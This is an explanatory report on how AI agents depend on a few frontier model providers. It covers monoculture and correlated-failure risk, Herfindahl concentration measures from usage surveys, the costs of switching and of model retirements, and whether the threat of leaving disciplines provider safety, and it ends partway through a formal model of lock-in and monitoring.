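# Model Substitutability and Monoculture Risk When AI Agents Share a Few Frontier Models

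## What agents built on the same model share

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans and takes actions through tools over many steps. A customer-service agent, for instance, might read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and write back to the customer. Companies sell hundreds of agent products, but few train the model their agent runs on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things in its surroundings as well as talk to a user. Nearly all of the 30 relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Besides those three companies, only Chinese developers used their own models.

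The company that trains a model or serves it to customers is its provider. The organisation that builds the model into a product or workflow is the deployer. Most deployers of agents depend on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. This dependence raises questions about substitutability and monoculture. Substitutability is how well and how cheaply one model can replace another in a given task. If deployers can switch easily, providers may have to behave better to keep them. Monoculture is the reliance of many separate users on the same component, or on components that fail alike. The word comes from farming, where a single pathogen can ruin every field planted with one variety. Staufer and colleagues say that price changes, service outages and safety regressions could affect many agents at once through the models they share.

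### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent, and a customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle. The message first reaches the harness, the software around the model that gives the agent its instructions, tools, memory and limits. The harness builds a prompt from the refund policy, the order record and the customer's message. It sends the prompt to the model, runs any tool call the model returns, and repeats until the job is done.

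Some retailers write this software themselves, while those that buy it share it with the vendor's other customers. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on an August survey in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for running agents: 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. In coding, the model and the harness often come from one company. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, put spending on coding agents at $34 billion a year in its annual study of enterprise AI, *2026* (2026), with $24 billion of that going to the laboratories' own products. A harness fault tends to look like a clerical error, such as dropping the last page of the refund policy or skipping a spending limit, and changing the model would not fix it.

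The request may then pass through a gateway, software that sends requests to any of several models through one interface. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers in 2025 and served millions of developers and end users. If a gateway stops working, it cuts off the agents that use it, even if their models have nothing else in common.

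Agents that use the same provider also share its interface, the address and message format through which software calls the model. Faults in the interface can be hard to notice. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied companies that host open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Some hosts answered a failed request with the status code for success and an empty body. A harness that didn't check for an empty body would treat that as a finished reply and close the kettle ticket. Other companies also adopt the message formats that providers devise. Among 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 offered each tested model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, against 3.6 for Anthropic's, so an agent written for Anthropic's format has far fewer hosts to choose from.

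Safety filters screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Providers run their own, and deployers can add more. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, supports only OpenAI models but adds Meta's PurpleLlama protection layer. Two agents on rival models can therefore share a filter. If a provider tightened its filter, every retail agent behind it might refuse to discuss returns of kitchen knives. A flaw in the filter would expose all those agents to the same attack.

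A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that it uses to turn a prompt into a reply. All deployers who call the same version use the same weights. A fault in the weights produces a fluent but wrong reply with no error message, such as one that misreads a date and says a kettle is out of guarantee. Agents using the same version therefore share a tendency to err on certain inputs, but they will not always err together, because their prompts differ and models usually choose words with some randomness.

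Finally, the model has to run on chips in a data centre owned by the provider or a cloud company. Faults at this layer cause slow responses, timeouts or no response at all. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its serving capacity (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). One cloud can also host competing models, which all go down if the cloud fails.

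Few people see an agent's whole stack. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness for its ChatGPT Agent, while HubSpot controls the orchestration and leaves much of the agent's design to its customers. Deployers also do not always know what they are running. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

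### Same weights, same provider, similar behaviour

"Built on the same model" can mean several things, and which failures agents share depends on which meaning applies. If two retailers use DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, through different hosts, they share the model's mistakes, but an outage at one host doesn't affect the other retailer. Even the mistakes may differ somewhat, because a host may compress the weights, change default settings or add filters under the same model name. Li and colleagues therefore treat what a customer buys as a bundle of model variant, host, message format, context limit, price, speed and reliability at a given time.

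If one retailer uses Anthropic's large Claude Opus and the other its small Claude Haiku, the weights differ but the company, terms of service and price list are the same. The interface and filters probably overlap a good deal. If one retailer uses GPT and the other Gemini, they have different providers, but their agents may still fail on the same tickets if the two models learned from similar data. This can be measured as error correlation, the degree to which two models fail on the same inputs, or give the same wrong answers, beyond chance.

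The academic definition of monoculture has widened to include these cases. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) used the term for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended it to similar systems and systems with common parts, and tested whether common parts lead to common failures. When systems shared training data, the same people reliably received bad outcomes from every system more often than the separate error rates would predict. Sharing a base model gave mixed results. Training only a thin final layer produced more uniform outcomes than adjusting the base model's weights. The base-model results apply only loosely to frontier models, because the experiments used small models of an earlier generation and deployers who steer a frontier model by prompt alone don't change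 its weights. The results are still a reason not to assume that agents with the same base model will fail identically.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing breaks down. In their model, two firms each hire one person, ranking candidates either by their own noisy judgement or by a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second must take the second name on the same list, which has the same errors. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does best by adopting the algorithm, but the two hires together are worse than if both firms had used their own judgement. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare. Both results concern firms competing for the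 same candidates. Support agents at separate retailers do not compete for refunds, so the older concern about correlated failure matters more for them, since their failures may coincide more often than independent failures would.

### Measuring concentration

How exposed a market is to one provider depends partly on how unevenly users spread across providers. The standard measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

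H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration index H equals 1 when one provider has a 100% share and 1/n when n providers have equal shares. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of providers, meaning how many equal providers would give the same concentration. A second version of the effective number, exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ), is based on entropy and gives small providers more weight.

Suppose three providers hold 60%, 30% and 10% of a market. H = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so 1/H is about 2.2. The entropy version gives about 2.5. With equal shares, both would give 3. On either measure, the market has the equivalent of somewhat more than two equal-sized providers, because the smallest provider has little weight.

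The answer also depends on the unit counted. Li and colleagues measured demand for hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests to hosts. The top five of 16 model families carried 87.4% of the displayed volume. The Herfindahl index (H) was 0.202, equivalent to about five families of equal size (1/H), and the entropy effective number was 6.55. But these "families" are closer to versions, and the two largest, which together carried 57.3% of the volume, both come from DeepSeek. Counting by laboratory, H is at least 0.573², or 0.33, and the effective number (1/H) is at most about 3. Neither count measures exposure to an outage at one host, because more than 20 companies served DeepSeek's models.

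### What the usage figures show

Two investors surveyed large companies, and each found that the laboratory it had backed ranked first. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, used a September 2026 poll of nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news report on the study. For the venture firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* gives the spending shares those executives expected for 2026. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payments by American businesses on Ramp, a corporate card and spending platform. Taboga estimates traffic on OpenRouter in tokens, the word fragments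 that models read and write.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Shares | Effective number (1/H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise spending on model interfaces | September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | about 2.4 |
| The Decoder | Large firms' expected model spending | 2026 | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Kharazian | Businesses paying each provider | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | none, since customers overlap |
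| Taboga | Tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | Closed models of four US laboratories, 23% together | not computable from the total |
| Li and colleagues | Requests for hosted open-weight models | Late 2025 | Top five families 87.4% | about 5 |

The spending surveys differ on which provider leads but show roughly the same market concentration, equivalent to two to three effective providers. Timing explains little of the difference over the leader, because Menlo Ventures already had Anthropic ahead in 2025, by 40% to 27%. The choice of respondents probably matters more, because the a16z survey left out AI coding start-ups, which are heavy buyers of Claude. Menlo Ventures' figures imply about 3.5 effective providers in 2025, so spending has become more concentrated within a year.

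The pattern on OpenRouter is nearly the reverse. The share of tokens going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 62% a year later, and then to 23% in July 2026. Their traffic grew almost fortyfold over the period, but traffic to other models grew faster. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, similarly reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on another gateway, Vercel's, in August.

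Open models have a smaller share of spending than of tokens mostly because they are cheaper. Menlo Ventures found that they had 19% of enterprise token use and 4% of model spending. According to 岳's account of the same study, open-model tokens cost an average of $0.13 per million and closed-model tokens about $0.70. At those prices, open models would account for 4.2% of spending, close to the reported 4%. Rankings on OpenRouter also differ between tokens and spending. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models held the top two places by tokens for five weeks running in November. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google overtook Anthropic in spending on 30 November for the first time that year.

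The rest comes from who is in the sample. Gateways attract developers who want to choose among models, and over half of OpenRouter's use in 2025 came from outside the United States. A bank that contracts directly with a laboratory does not appear in gateway data. About 89% of AI Ping's requests came from within China, and the study covers no closed models. The Ramp figures count a firm that spends $20 the same as one that spends millions, although 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Ramp data, 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least half of those paid both leading laboratories.

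None of these samples measures how many agents there are or what they are allowed to do. Spending is the best available guide to which provider's failure would hurt large Western companies, and it is concentrated among a few providers. Token counts are a better guide to the volume of automated work, and gateway traffic is also concentrated, though in a different way. In early December, one DeepSeek model handled 77.8 trillion tokens, about six times as many as the next model, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

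### Easy to replace, alike in failure

Suppose the retailer wants a second model to take over when the first is unavailable. It tests a candidate on 1,000 old tickets, and the candidate agrees with the current model on every one. This makes the candidate a perfect substitute. The retailer can switch in an afternoon, its current provider knows this, and refunds can continue during an outage. But if the current model got 100 of those tickets wrong, the candidate got the same 100 wrong, so having it as a fallback doesn't protect anyone from those mistakes.

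A different candidate might also fail on 100 tickets, with only ten of them in common, as expected if the two models' failures were independent. Its average score would be the same, but it would be much more useful for catching errors. The retailer would, however, have to check the 180 tickets on which exactly one of the two models is right. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work on the Rashomon effect, where many tasks have a range of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

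Substitutability and shared failure do not necessarily increase together. They do when models become interchangeable by giving the same answers, right and wrong. A deployer who picks a fallback because it agrees with the current model is selecting for shared errors as well as shared correct answers. This similarity makes it easier to switch providers, but it also makes switching less useful as protection against the current model's errors.

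## What it takes to replace a model

The retailer with the support agent could switch models in an afternoon only if the new model worked with all the software built around the old one. In practice, some of that software has to change, and people have to check the result. The switching cost is everything a deployer must spend or lose to change its model or provider. Lock-in is when switching costs keep a customer with a provider it would otherwise leave.

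### From identifier to contract

The retailer starts with the identifier, the string in each request that names the model. Changing it can take a one-line edit, but developers often scatter the name through their code. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines how open-source projects moved off models that providers were retiring. In 94% of the moves, developers had to edit source code, not just a configuration file, and in 26% they had to change the name in three or more files.

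Each request also carries parameters, such as the maximum length of the reply and the temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses words. A new model may reject a setting that the old one accepted. Kim found projects where developers changed the model name but the application still didn't work, because the replacement rejected the old length setting or any temperature other than the default.

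Prompts take longer to adapt because developers tune them to one model by trial and error. The retailer may have told its old model never to promise a refund before checking the order. A more literal model might treat that instruction as a ban on discussing refunds at all. Kim cites experiments in which accuracy fell substantially when researchers moved a prompt to another model without re-optimising it. Kim also cites a case study from Tursio, a software company that had to rework its prompts twice when OpenAI retired the models it used.

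An agent must also pick the right tool and fill in its fields correctly, and skill in conversation is a poor predictor of how well a model does this. A router is a program that chooses a model for each request, and *Switchcraft* (2026) describes one built for tool calling. A router trained mostly on chat tasks, choosing from a similar set of models, reached 77.5% accuracy, about five points below Switchcraft. The retailer therefore can't assume that a new model will issue refunds as well as the current one just because it writes equally good replies.

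Stored context includes past conversations, the agent's notes on customers and any index it uses to search documents. The retailer can copy plain text to another provider, but it must rebuild the search index if a different model will produce the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent what each document is about. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on the deployer's own examples, makes switching even harder. It changes the weights of the old base model, so the retailer has to repeat the training on the new one.

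The retailer then has to test the replacement ticket by ticket, since two models with the same average score can fail on different tickets. Few of the projects in Kim's sample seem to have done such testing. Only 4.5% of the notes developers attached to their code changes mentioned an evaluation or a test suite.

Adding a new provider also takes work outside the code. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) notes that each vendor needs a security review, and that vendors send bills in incompatible formats and have separate consoles for tracking use. The retailer's lawyers have to agree on terms for handling customer data, and the retailer may still owe its old provider money under a minimum-spend contract.

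A gateway takes over some of this work by handling the message format, the account and the bill. OpenRouter, one such gateway, also lets developers compare prices and name fallback models in advance (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025). A common tool protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol that Anthropic published in 2024, lets the retailer connect its refund and order-lookup tools to another harness without rewriting them. The work on prompts, fine-tuning and tests remains, and the security review may grow because customers' messages now pass through the gateway company as well.

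Projects that already had a gateway or similar layer added a median of 20 lines of code when they changed model, while projects without one added 8. The projects with a layer were probably more complex to begin with, but these figures don't establish Kim's conclusion that a layer makes the fix smaller. A router that learns which model suits which request also adds work. The *Switchcraft* router needs retraining whenever its set of eight models changes, although even without retraining it was still more accurate than two newer models.

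### Invest, then harvest

Klemperer (2005) explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that customers face switching costs when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment they made for their current one. The retailer's tuned prompts are such an investment. They give its provider some power to charge more later, and providers compete early to win the customers they will have that power over.

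Suppose two identical providers can each serve the retailer for $10,000 a year, and switching costs $4,000. In the second year the rival can't profitably offer less than $10,000, so the current provider can charge almost $14,000 before the retailer gains by leaving. Both providers foresee this in the first year, and each will accept a loss of up to $4,000 to win the customer. Competition drives the first year's price down to $6,000. With c as the yearly cost of service and s as the switching cost, and ignoring interest:

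first price = c − s; second price = c + s; total = 2c

The provider gives up revenue in the first year and recovers it in the second, so the retailer pays $20,000 in total, the same as it would have paid without switching costs.

Early price competition usually doesn't fully compensate customers for the higher prices they pay once they are locked in. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, showed that customers respond less to a low opening price when they know that a provider with a large market share will charge more later. This weakens early competition. If a provider must charge old and new customers the same price, it also gains more from keeping that price high as its number of locked-in customers grows, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect.

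High prices at a large provider leave room for a rival to undercut it. *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988) analyses a model in which the firm with attached customers typically concentrates on serving them and concedes new buyers to its competitor, even where there are economies of scale. Switching costs thus make it easier for an entrant to win new customers but harder to take existing customers from another firm. Klemperer thought that switching costs usually raise prices on balance, but conceded that there was little convincing evidence outside a few laboratory experiments.

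Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price while they were on sale, and that successors often launched at about the same price. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of capability fell steeply, by a factor of about 1,000 in two years for models as good as GPT-4. A customer that stayed with an old closed model therefore paid increasingly more than the market rate, even if its own price never rose. This has the same effect as harvesting, where a provider raises prices on customers who are locked in, whether or not the provider intends it.

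*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) lists introductory offers among the ways firms win customers before lock-in, and new entrants have behaved much as the theory predicts. When xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, it subsidised the price and struck deals with coding applications, one of which offered the model free. Within a week the model had a very large share of OpenRouter traffic, but use of other leading models carried on as before, so its traffic was new work rather than work taken from incumbents. The same reasoning applies to quality, and so to safety, because locked-in customers seldom have a contract that fixes future quality either.

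### What happened when providers retired models

When a provider retires a model, every customer still using it has to replace it. This happens often, because models now last 6–12 months, down from 18–24, according to trackers that Kim cites. To find out how developers cope, Kim searched GitHub, a large host of public code, for commits (recorded changes to a program). The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits, across 17,703 projects, that seemed to involve moving off an old model. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of these, 3,933 involved models that had already shut down.

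Two graduate researchers independently labelled 300 of the matched commits. They agreed that 62% recorded a genuine move away from the retired model. The rest were mostly updates to lists and documentation, or moves to the retired model. Kim weighted the results to account for this and estimated that developers made 82% of genuine migrations after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The unweighted figure was 72%. Half the migrations came more than 39 days after shutdown.

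A late migration doesn't always mean a broken product. The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to something in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up. So about a third of all genuine migrations were visibly late repairs. Some faults were hard to see because, in 8% of genuine migrations, the program had caught the error from the missing model and shown the user something else. One application for identifying dog breeds, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

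Projects with over 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, migrated late as often as those with no stars. Experience did not reduce the share of late migrations either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late at the first retirement and 73% at later ones, although the later fixes came sooner.

Notice periods seem to matter more. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days, while preview models from OpenAI or Google may get only two weeks. Developers made 89% of their moves off Anthropic's models after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, only 13% of moves came after shutdown. Kim estimates that each doubling of the notice period cut the odds of moving after shutdown by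 61% to 65%.

However, much of the case for long notice rests on the Assistants API, and developers had a reason to plan for that retirement because they had to rewrite their code. Late shares ranged from 59% to 97% for five OpenAI retirements with about six to eight months' notice, and from 79% to 97% for Anthropic retirements with 60 to 76 days' notice. Six months' notice may therefore be only modestly better than two. A date that can move may not prompt developers to leave sooner either. Google postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March to June 2026, and developers left at a nearly constant rate before and after both dates.

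The size of the job depended on what the developers had built. Kim's medians, which are unweighted, were as follows:

| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed | Lines added | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agents and tool calls | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Document retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned models | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

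An agent required about ten times as many new lines of code as a plain prompt. The figure for fine-tuned models is less certain because it is based on 62 cases. In the smaller set the researchers checked by hand, the medians for the three heavier types were between 224 and 411 lines, compared with 7 for prompts alone. Line counts also leave out the hours developers spend on testing and approval, which could easily exceed the hours they spend editing.

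Few developers switched provider when they had to replace a model. Among the 2,236 migrations whose notes named a destination, 8% went to a different provider and a further 16% added a second one. Most of the rest moved to a newer model from the same company. Developers who reported a breakage were no more likely to leave than those who didn't. Switching takes less extra work during a forced change, since some of the work is unavoidable anyway, but the successor from the same company usually needs the least rewriting. Many developers may also have simply liked the successor. The data can't distinguish developers who stayed because they were satisfied from those who stayed because they were locked in.

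They also come from public code, which includes many hobby projects and leaves out the private systems of banks and large retailers. Kim's method misses developers who abandoned a project or changed models without naming the old one. It also excludes moves made more than 30 days before the retirement notice, such as an earlier switch to a better or cheaper rival. The 8% is therefore the rate of leaving at a retirement, and the overall rate could be higher.

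### Moving a long conversation

Agents resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. To avoid repeating the computation, providers cache the processed form of the earlier text and charge much less for it when the agent sends it again. A new provider doesn't have this cache, so it charges full price for the entire history.

In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent identical histories of 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens to a DeepSeek model with a warm cache, which already held the text, and to a Qwen model with a cold one. They repeated this 20 times at each length, with a unique marker in every sentence so that the cold cache stayed cold. At 10,000 tokens, switching to Qwen cost 1,225% more than staying with DeepSeek, or about 13 times as much. The increase was 2,412% at 100,000 tokens and 2,529% at 200,000,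 or about 25 and 26 times as much.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless do not regard this premium as a penalty for switching. It measures the value of the old cache, because a customer who moves loses the discount on text the old provider has already processed. When they also sent the history to DeepSeek with a cold cache, Qwen's cold price was 44% to 47% lower, so Qwen was cheaper for anyone starting afresh. The discount also reflects real costs. On a small model they ran themselves, a cache hit cut the computing cost of a 65,536-token request by a factor of 237.

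Moving a conversation with a 200,000-token history to the Qwen model costs about three US cents at its list price of 0.8 yuan per million uncached tokens, and the new provider can then cache the history too. Moving a million such conversations at once would cost a deployer about $30,000. The delay could be more of a nuisance. At 200,000 tokens, the Qwen model took 70.6 seconds to begin its reply from a cold cache, while DeepSeek took 1.5 seconds from a warm one. Most of that gap came from the Qwen service itself, which took 41.4 seconds even with a warm cache.

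The experiment covered only two providers, so the percentages don't carry over to other pairs. The premium comes partly from Qwen splitting the same text into about 1.4 times as many tokens, and partly from the two companies' list prices. It would be very small for an agent with short conversations, and is largest for software that switches providers repeatedly during long tasks.

### Stated and observed switching

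Switching AI vendors is often harder than executives expect. Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications and AI models, polled 542 American executives and decision-makers in early 2026. Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, reports that 89% believed they could switch vendors within four weeks. Two-thirds had already tried a migration. Of those, 42% called it smooth, and the other 58% said it had failed or had taken much more effort than expected.

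Zapier markets its product as a remedy for lock-in, so it benefits from answers like these. The poll also covered AI vendors in general, so a "migration" could involve replacing a whole application, not just the model inside it. A move can be harder than expected yet still finish within a month, so the two results conflict less than Flanigan suggests. Still, they show that a manager's estimate of switching time is weak evidence that a fallback would work.

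Provider changes are less common than the confidence would suggest. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites an industry survey in which 11% of enterprise teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. This is consistent with Kim's finding that developers add a provider more often than they leave one.

Market shares move much faster. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 carried about 60% of its traffic, and that none of them had been on the market in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. But some of this turnover was between models from the same provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models hardly changed.

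Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. They compared companies hosting the same open-weight model on the same day, to hold model quality constant, and found an elasticity of −1.11. On that estimate, a host that cut its price by 10% would process about 12% more tokens but earn only about 1% more revenue. This is a weak response, given that customers can get the same weights from another host through the same gateway. Some of the response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which takes price into account when it picks a host.

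The figure is weak evidence of how readily customers change from one model to another. A simpler comparison across models gave −0.55, but this understates customers' sensitivity to price because better models both cost more and attract more use. A deployer that has to redo prompts and tests to change models would presumably respond more slowly than one changing hosts, though neither estimate measures this.

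Customers pay a premium for closed models, and switching costs can't explain all of it. Taboga cites data from May to September 2025, when closed models carried roughly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of closed models' performance. Taboga interprets the premium as payment for reliability, integration and avoiding migration costs. But changing models is comparatively easy on a gateway like OpenRouter, and the missing 10% of performance may matter a great deal to an agent that has to get 30 steps right in a row.

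The leading closed models' share of OpenRouter's traffic had fallen steeply by July 2026 despite these switching costs. Taboga concludes that such costs slow the movement of work but don't prevent it. The use of closed models kept growing in absolute terms, so much of the shift may have come from new work going to cheaper models, as in Farrell and Shapiro's theory, rather than from old customers leaving.

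Multihoming, the use of models from more than one provider at the same time, would make later switching easier. The best data on individual firms come from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, which suggests they were experimenting with other models more than maintaining a working alternative. Fewer firms probably used more than one provider, since OpenAI made the only widely used models on Azure at the time.

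Later data from OpenRouter only partly confirm this. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses licensed records of individual accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. The median account sent 93% of its tokens to one model, but that median includes the 40% of accounts that never used a second. A quarter of all accounts, or about two-fifths of those that used two or more models, sent less than 60% to their most-used model. Gateway customers therefore seem to spread their work more than Azure's did. However, these shares are totals over the life of each account, so some customers may have switched from one model to another rather than used several at once.

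Borri and colleagues also report that 70% of accounts used at least two providers, although only 60% used two or more models. These figures are consistent if "provider" includes companies that host a model, but then the 70% doesn't measure how many accounts used models from more than one laboratory. The median account was active on three days, so many of the accounts were trials.

### The comparison with cloud computing

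Cloud computing is an older market in which customers also rent a service and build their software around it. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud provider each year. Large customers were more likely than small ones to use several clouds, but they still spent most of their money with one.

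Anyone who has replaced a model would recognize some of the causes. Clouds differ in their features and interfaces, and staff who know one often lack the skills for another. Cloud companies also charged egress fees for moving data out, which most affected small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Agreements to spend a minimum amount were widespread, but the CMA decided they did not harm competition, because rivals could profitably bid against them.

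Each year 11% of enterprise teams change model provider, more than ten times the rate at which British customers change cloud provider. The two figures count different things, but a gap in this direction is expected, because a company keeps its databases and programs in its cloud, while a model that works from prompts alone holds almost nothing of the customer's. Agents could narrow the gap. If the retailer leaves its agent's memory, tools and harness on the provider's platform, changing provider means moving stored data and rewriting software, much as changing cloud does. Developers have already had to rewrite their code to leave OpenAI's Assistants API.

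Regulatory pressure has lowered some barriers between clouds. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), Microsoft and Amazon reduced or removed egress fees for customers who switch or use several clouds, and agreed to apply European interoperability standards in Britain. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to open, for the time being, the further investigations that its inquiry group had recommended. Differences in features and staff skills take longer to overcome than fees, which a company can abolish by changing its price list. These differences are also more like the prompts and tests that tie a deployer to a model.

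## Whether the threat of leaving makes providers safer

Few deployers change provider in a given year, but the threat of leaving can still work. A provider that expects to lose customers if its work is careless has a reason to take more care before any of them leave. This effect, called market discipline, is the main argument that substitutability makes AI safer. The easier a model is to replace, the more credible the threat.

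The argument holds only if buyers can tell how safe each model is and bear the harm that an unsafe one causes. A safer model must also be available, and switching to it must take little money or effort. Finally, losing a customer must hurt the provider.

### Testing the conditions

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 50,000 tickets a year, and one in 1,000 ends in a serious mistake, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. Each mistake costs the retailer $500, and a rival model makes half as many. Switching would prevent 25 mistakes and save $12,500 a year, for a one-off cost of $4,000, as in the earlier pricing example. The retailer should leave, and a provider that foresaw this would try to halve its error rate before the retailer left.

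To act on this, the retailer must know both error rates. Telling one mistake in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would take about 47,000 tickets per model (at a 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). That is nearly a year's traffic for each model, and someone would have to check every outcome. Frequent faults show up in a much smaller test. Outside researchers can't always supply the missing information. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) points out that they often can't reproduce a provider's safety claims because the provider restricts their access.

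The retailer also has less reason to switch if it doesn't bear the full cost of the mistakes. If its customers absorb 80% of that cost without complaining, switching saves the retailer only $2,500 a year. It would need more than a year and a half to recover the $4,000, and by then the provider may well have retired the model. For some harms the deployer pays nothing. An agent that helps write fraudulent emails harms the people who receive them, and a fraudster choosing between two models would prefer the one that helps. Market discipline should therefore work best for reliability and data security, where failures cost the buyer money, and worst for misuse.

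A safer model may not exist. Enterprise spending is concentrated in the equivalent of two or three providers, and if all of them have the same weakness, the retailer gains nothing by switching. A rival can also be safer in one respect and worse in another, such as being less likely to leak addresses but easier to talk into an undeserved refund. Even if the rival is safer overall, an agent with tools and stored data is expensive to move to another provider.

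OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their revenue from a small fraction of their business customers, so a large bank can get a provider's attention by threatening to leave. The kettle retailer probably can't, unless many small customers leave over the same fault. A provider short of chips may hardly mind losing customers, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else. Moonshot AI was presumably in this position when it paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3.

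Some providers could even profit from serving a customer badly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that sells access to application companies and also competes with them through its own application, as Anthropic does with its coding agent Claude Code. If the provider gives a competitor slower or less reliable service, it wins some of the competitor's users, but it loses access fees if the competitor closes or takes its traffic elsewhere. In the model, the provider degrades service only when the gain exceeds the loss. Gateways make it easier for the competitor to leave, so the provider risks losing more fees and has less incentive to degrade service. The model covers speed, reliability and features, but not safety. It also has only one provider, so it doesn't distinguish between a competitor that moves elsewhere and one that goes out of business.

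### Lock-in, monitoring and fines

Burnat and Davidson model in detail how switching costs could affect safety. Their model has a provider, which they call the vendor, and a deployer. It represents the regulator only as a set of fixed rules.

The provider moves first. It chooses auditability, t, which is how easily others can gather evidence about its system, and mitigation, e, which is work that makes harm less likely. The deployer sees both choices and adopts the system if auditability meets a fixed procurement floor. It then decides how much monitoring, m, to do. Finally, harm either occurs or doesn't, and the regulator can impose a penalty if there is usable evidence.

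Mitigation reduces the chance of harm one for one from a starting risk θ, and evidence becomes more likely with both auditability and monitoring:

chance of harm = θ − e

chance of evidence: p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

The constants α and β set how much evidence auditability and monitoring produce. With evidence in hand, the deployer can recover some of its loss from the provider. A deployer that can leave freely recovers a share δ. One with a switching cost of s has less bargaining power and recovers less:

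effective recourse = δ/(1 + s)

When the switching cost s is 1, the deployer has half its original recourse, and when s is 9, it has a tenth. The switching cost is an index with no units, so it doesn't measure time or money.

The deployer adds monitoring until a little more would cost as much as it would recover. With β and the cost of monitoring set to 1, this gives

m = κ × δ/(1 + s) × (θ − e) × (1 − p)

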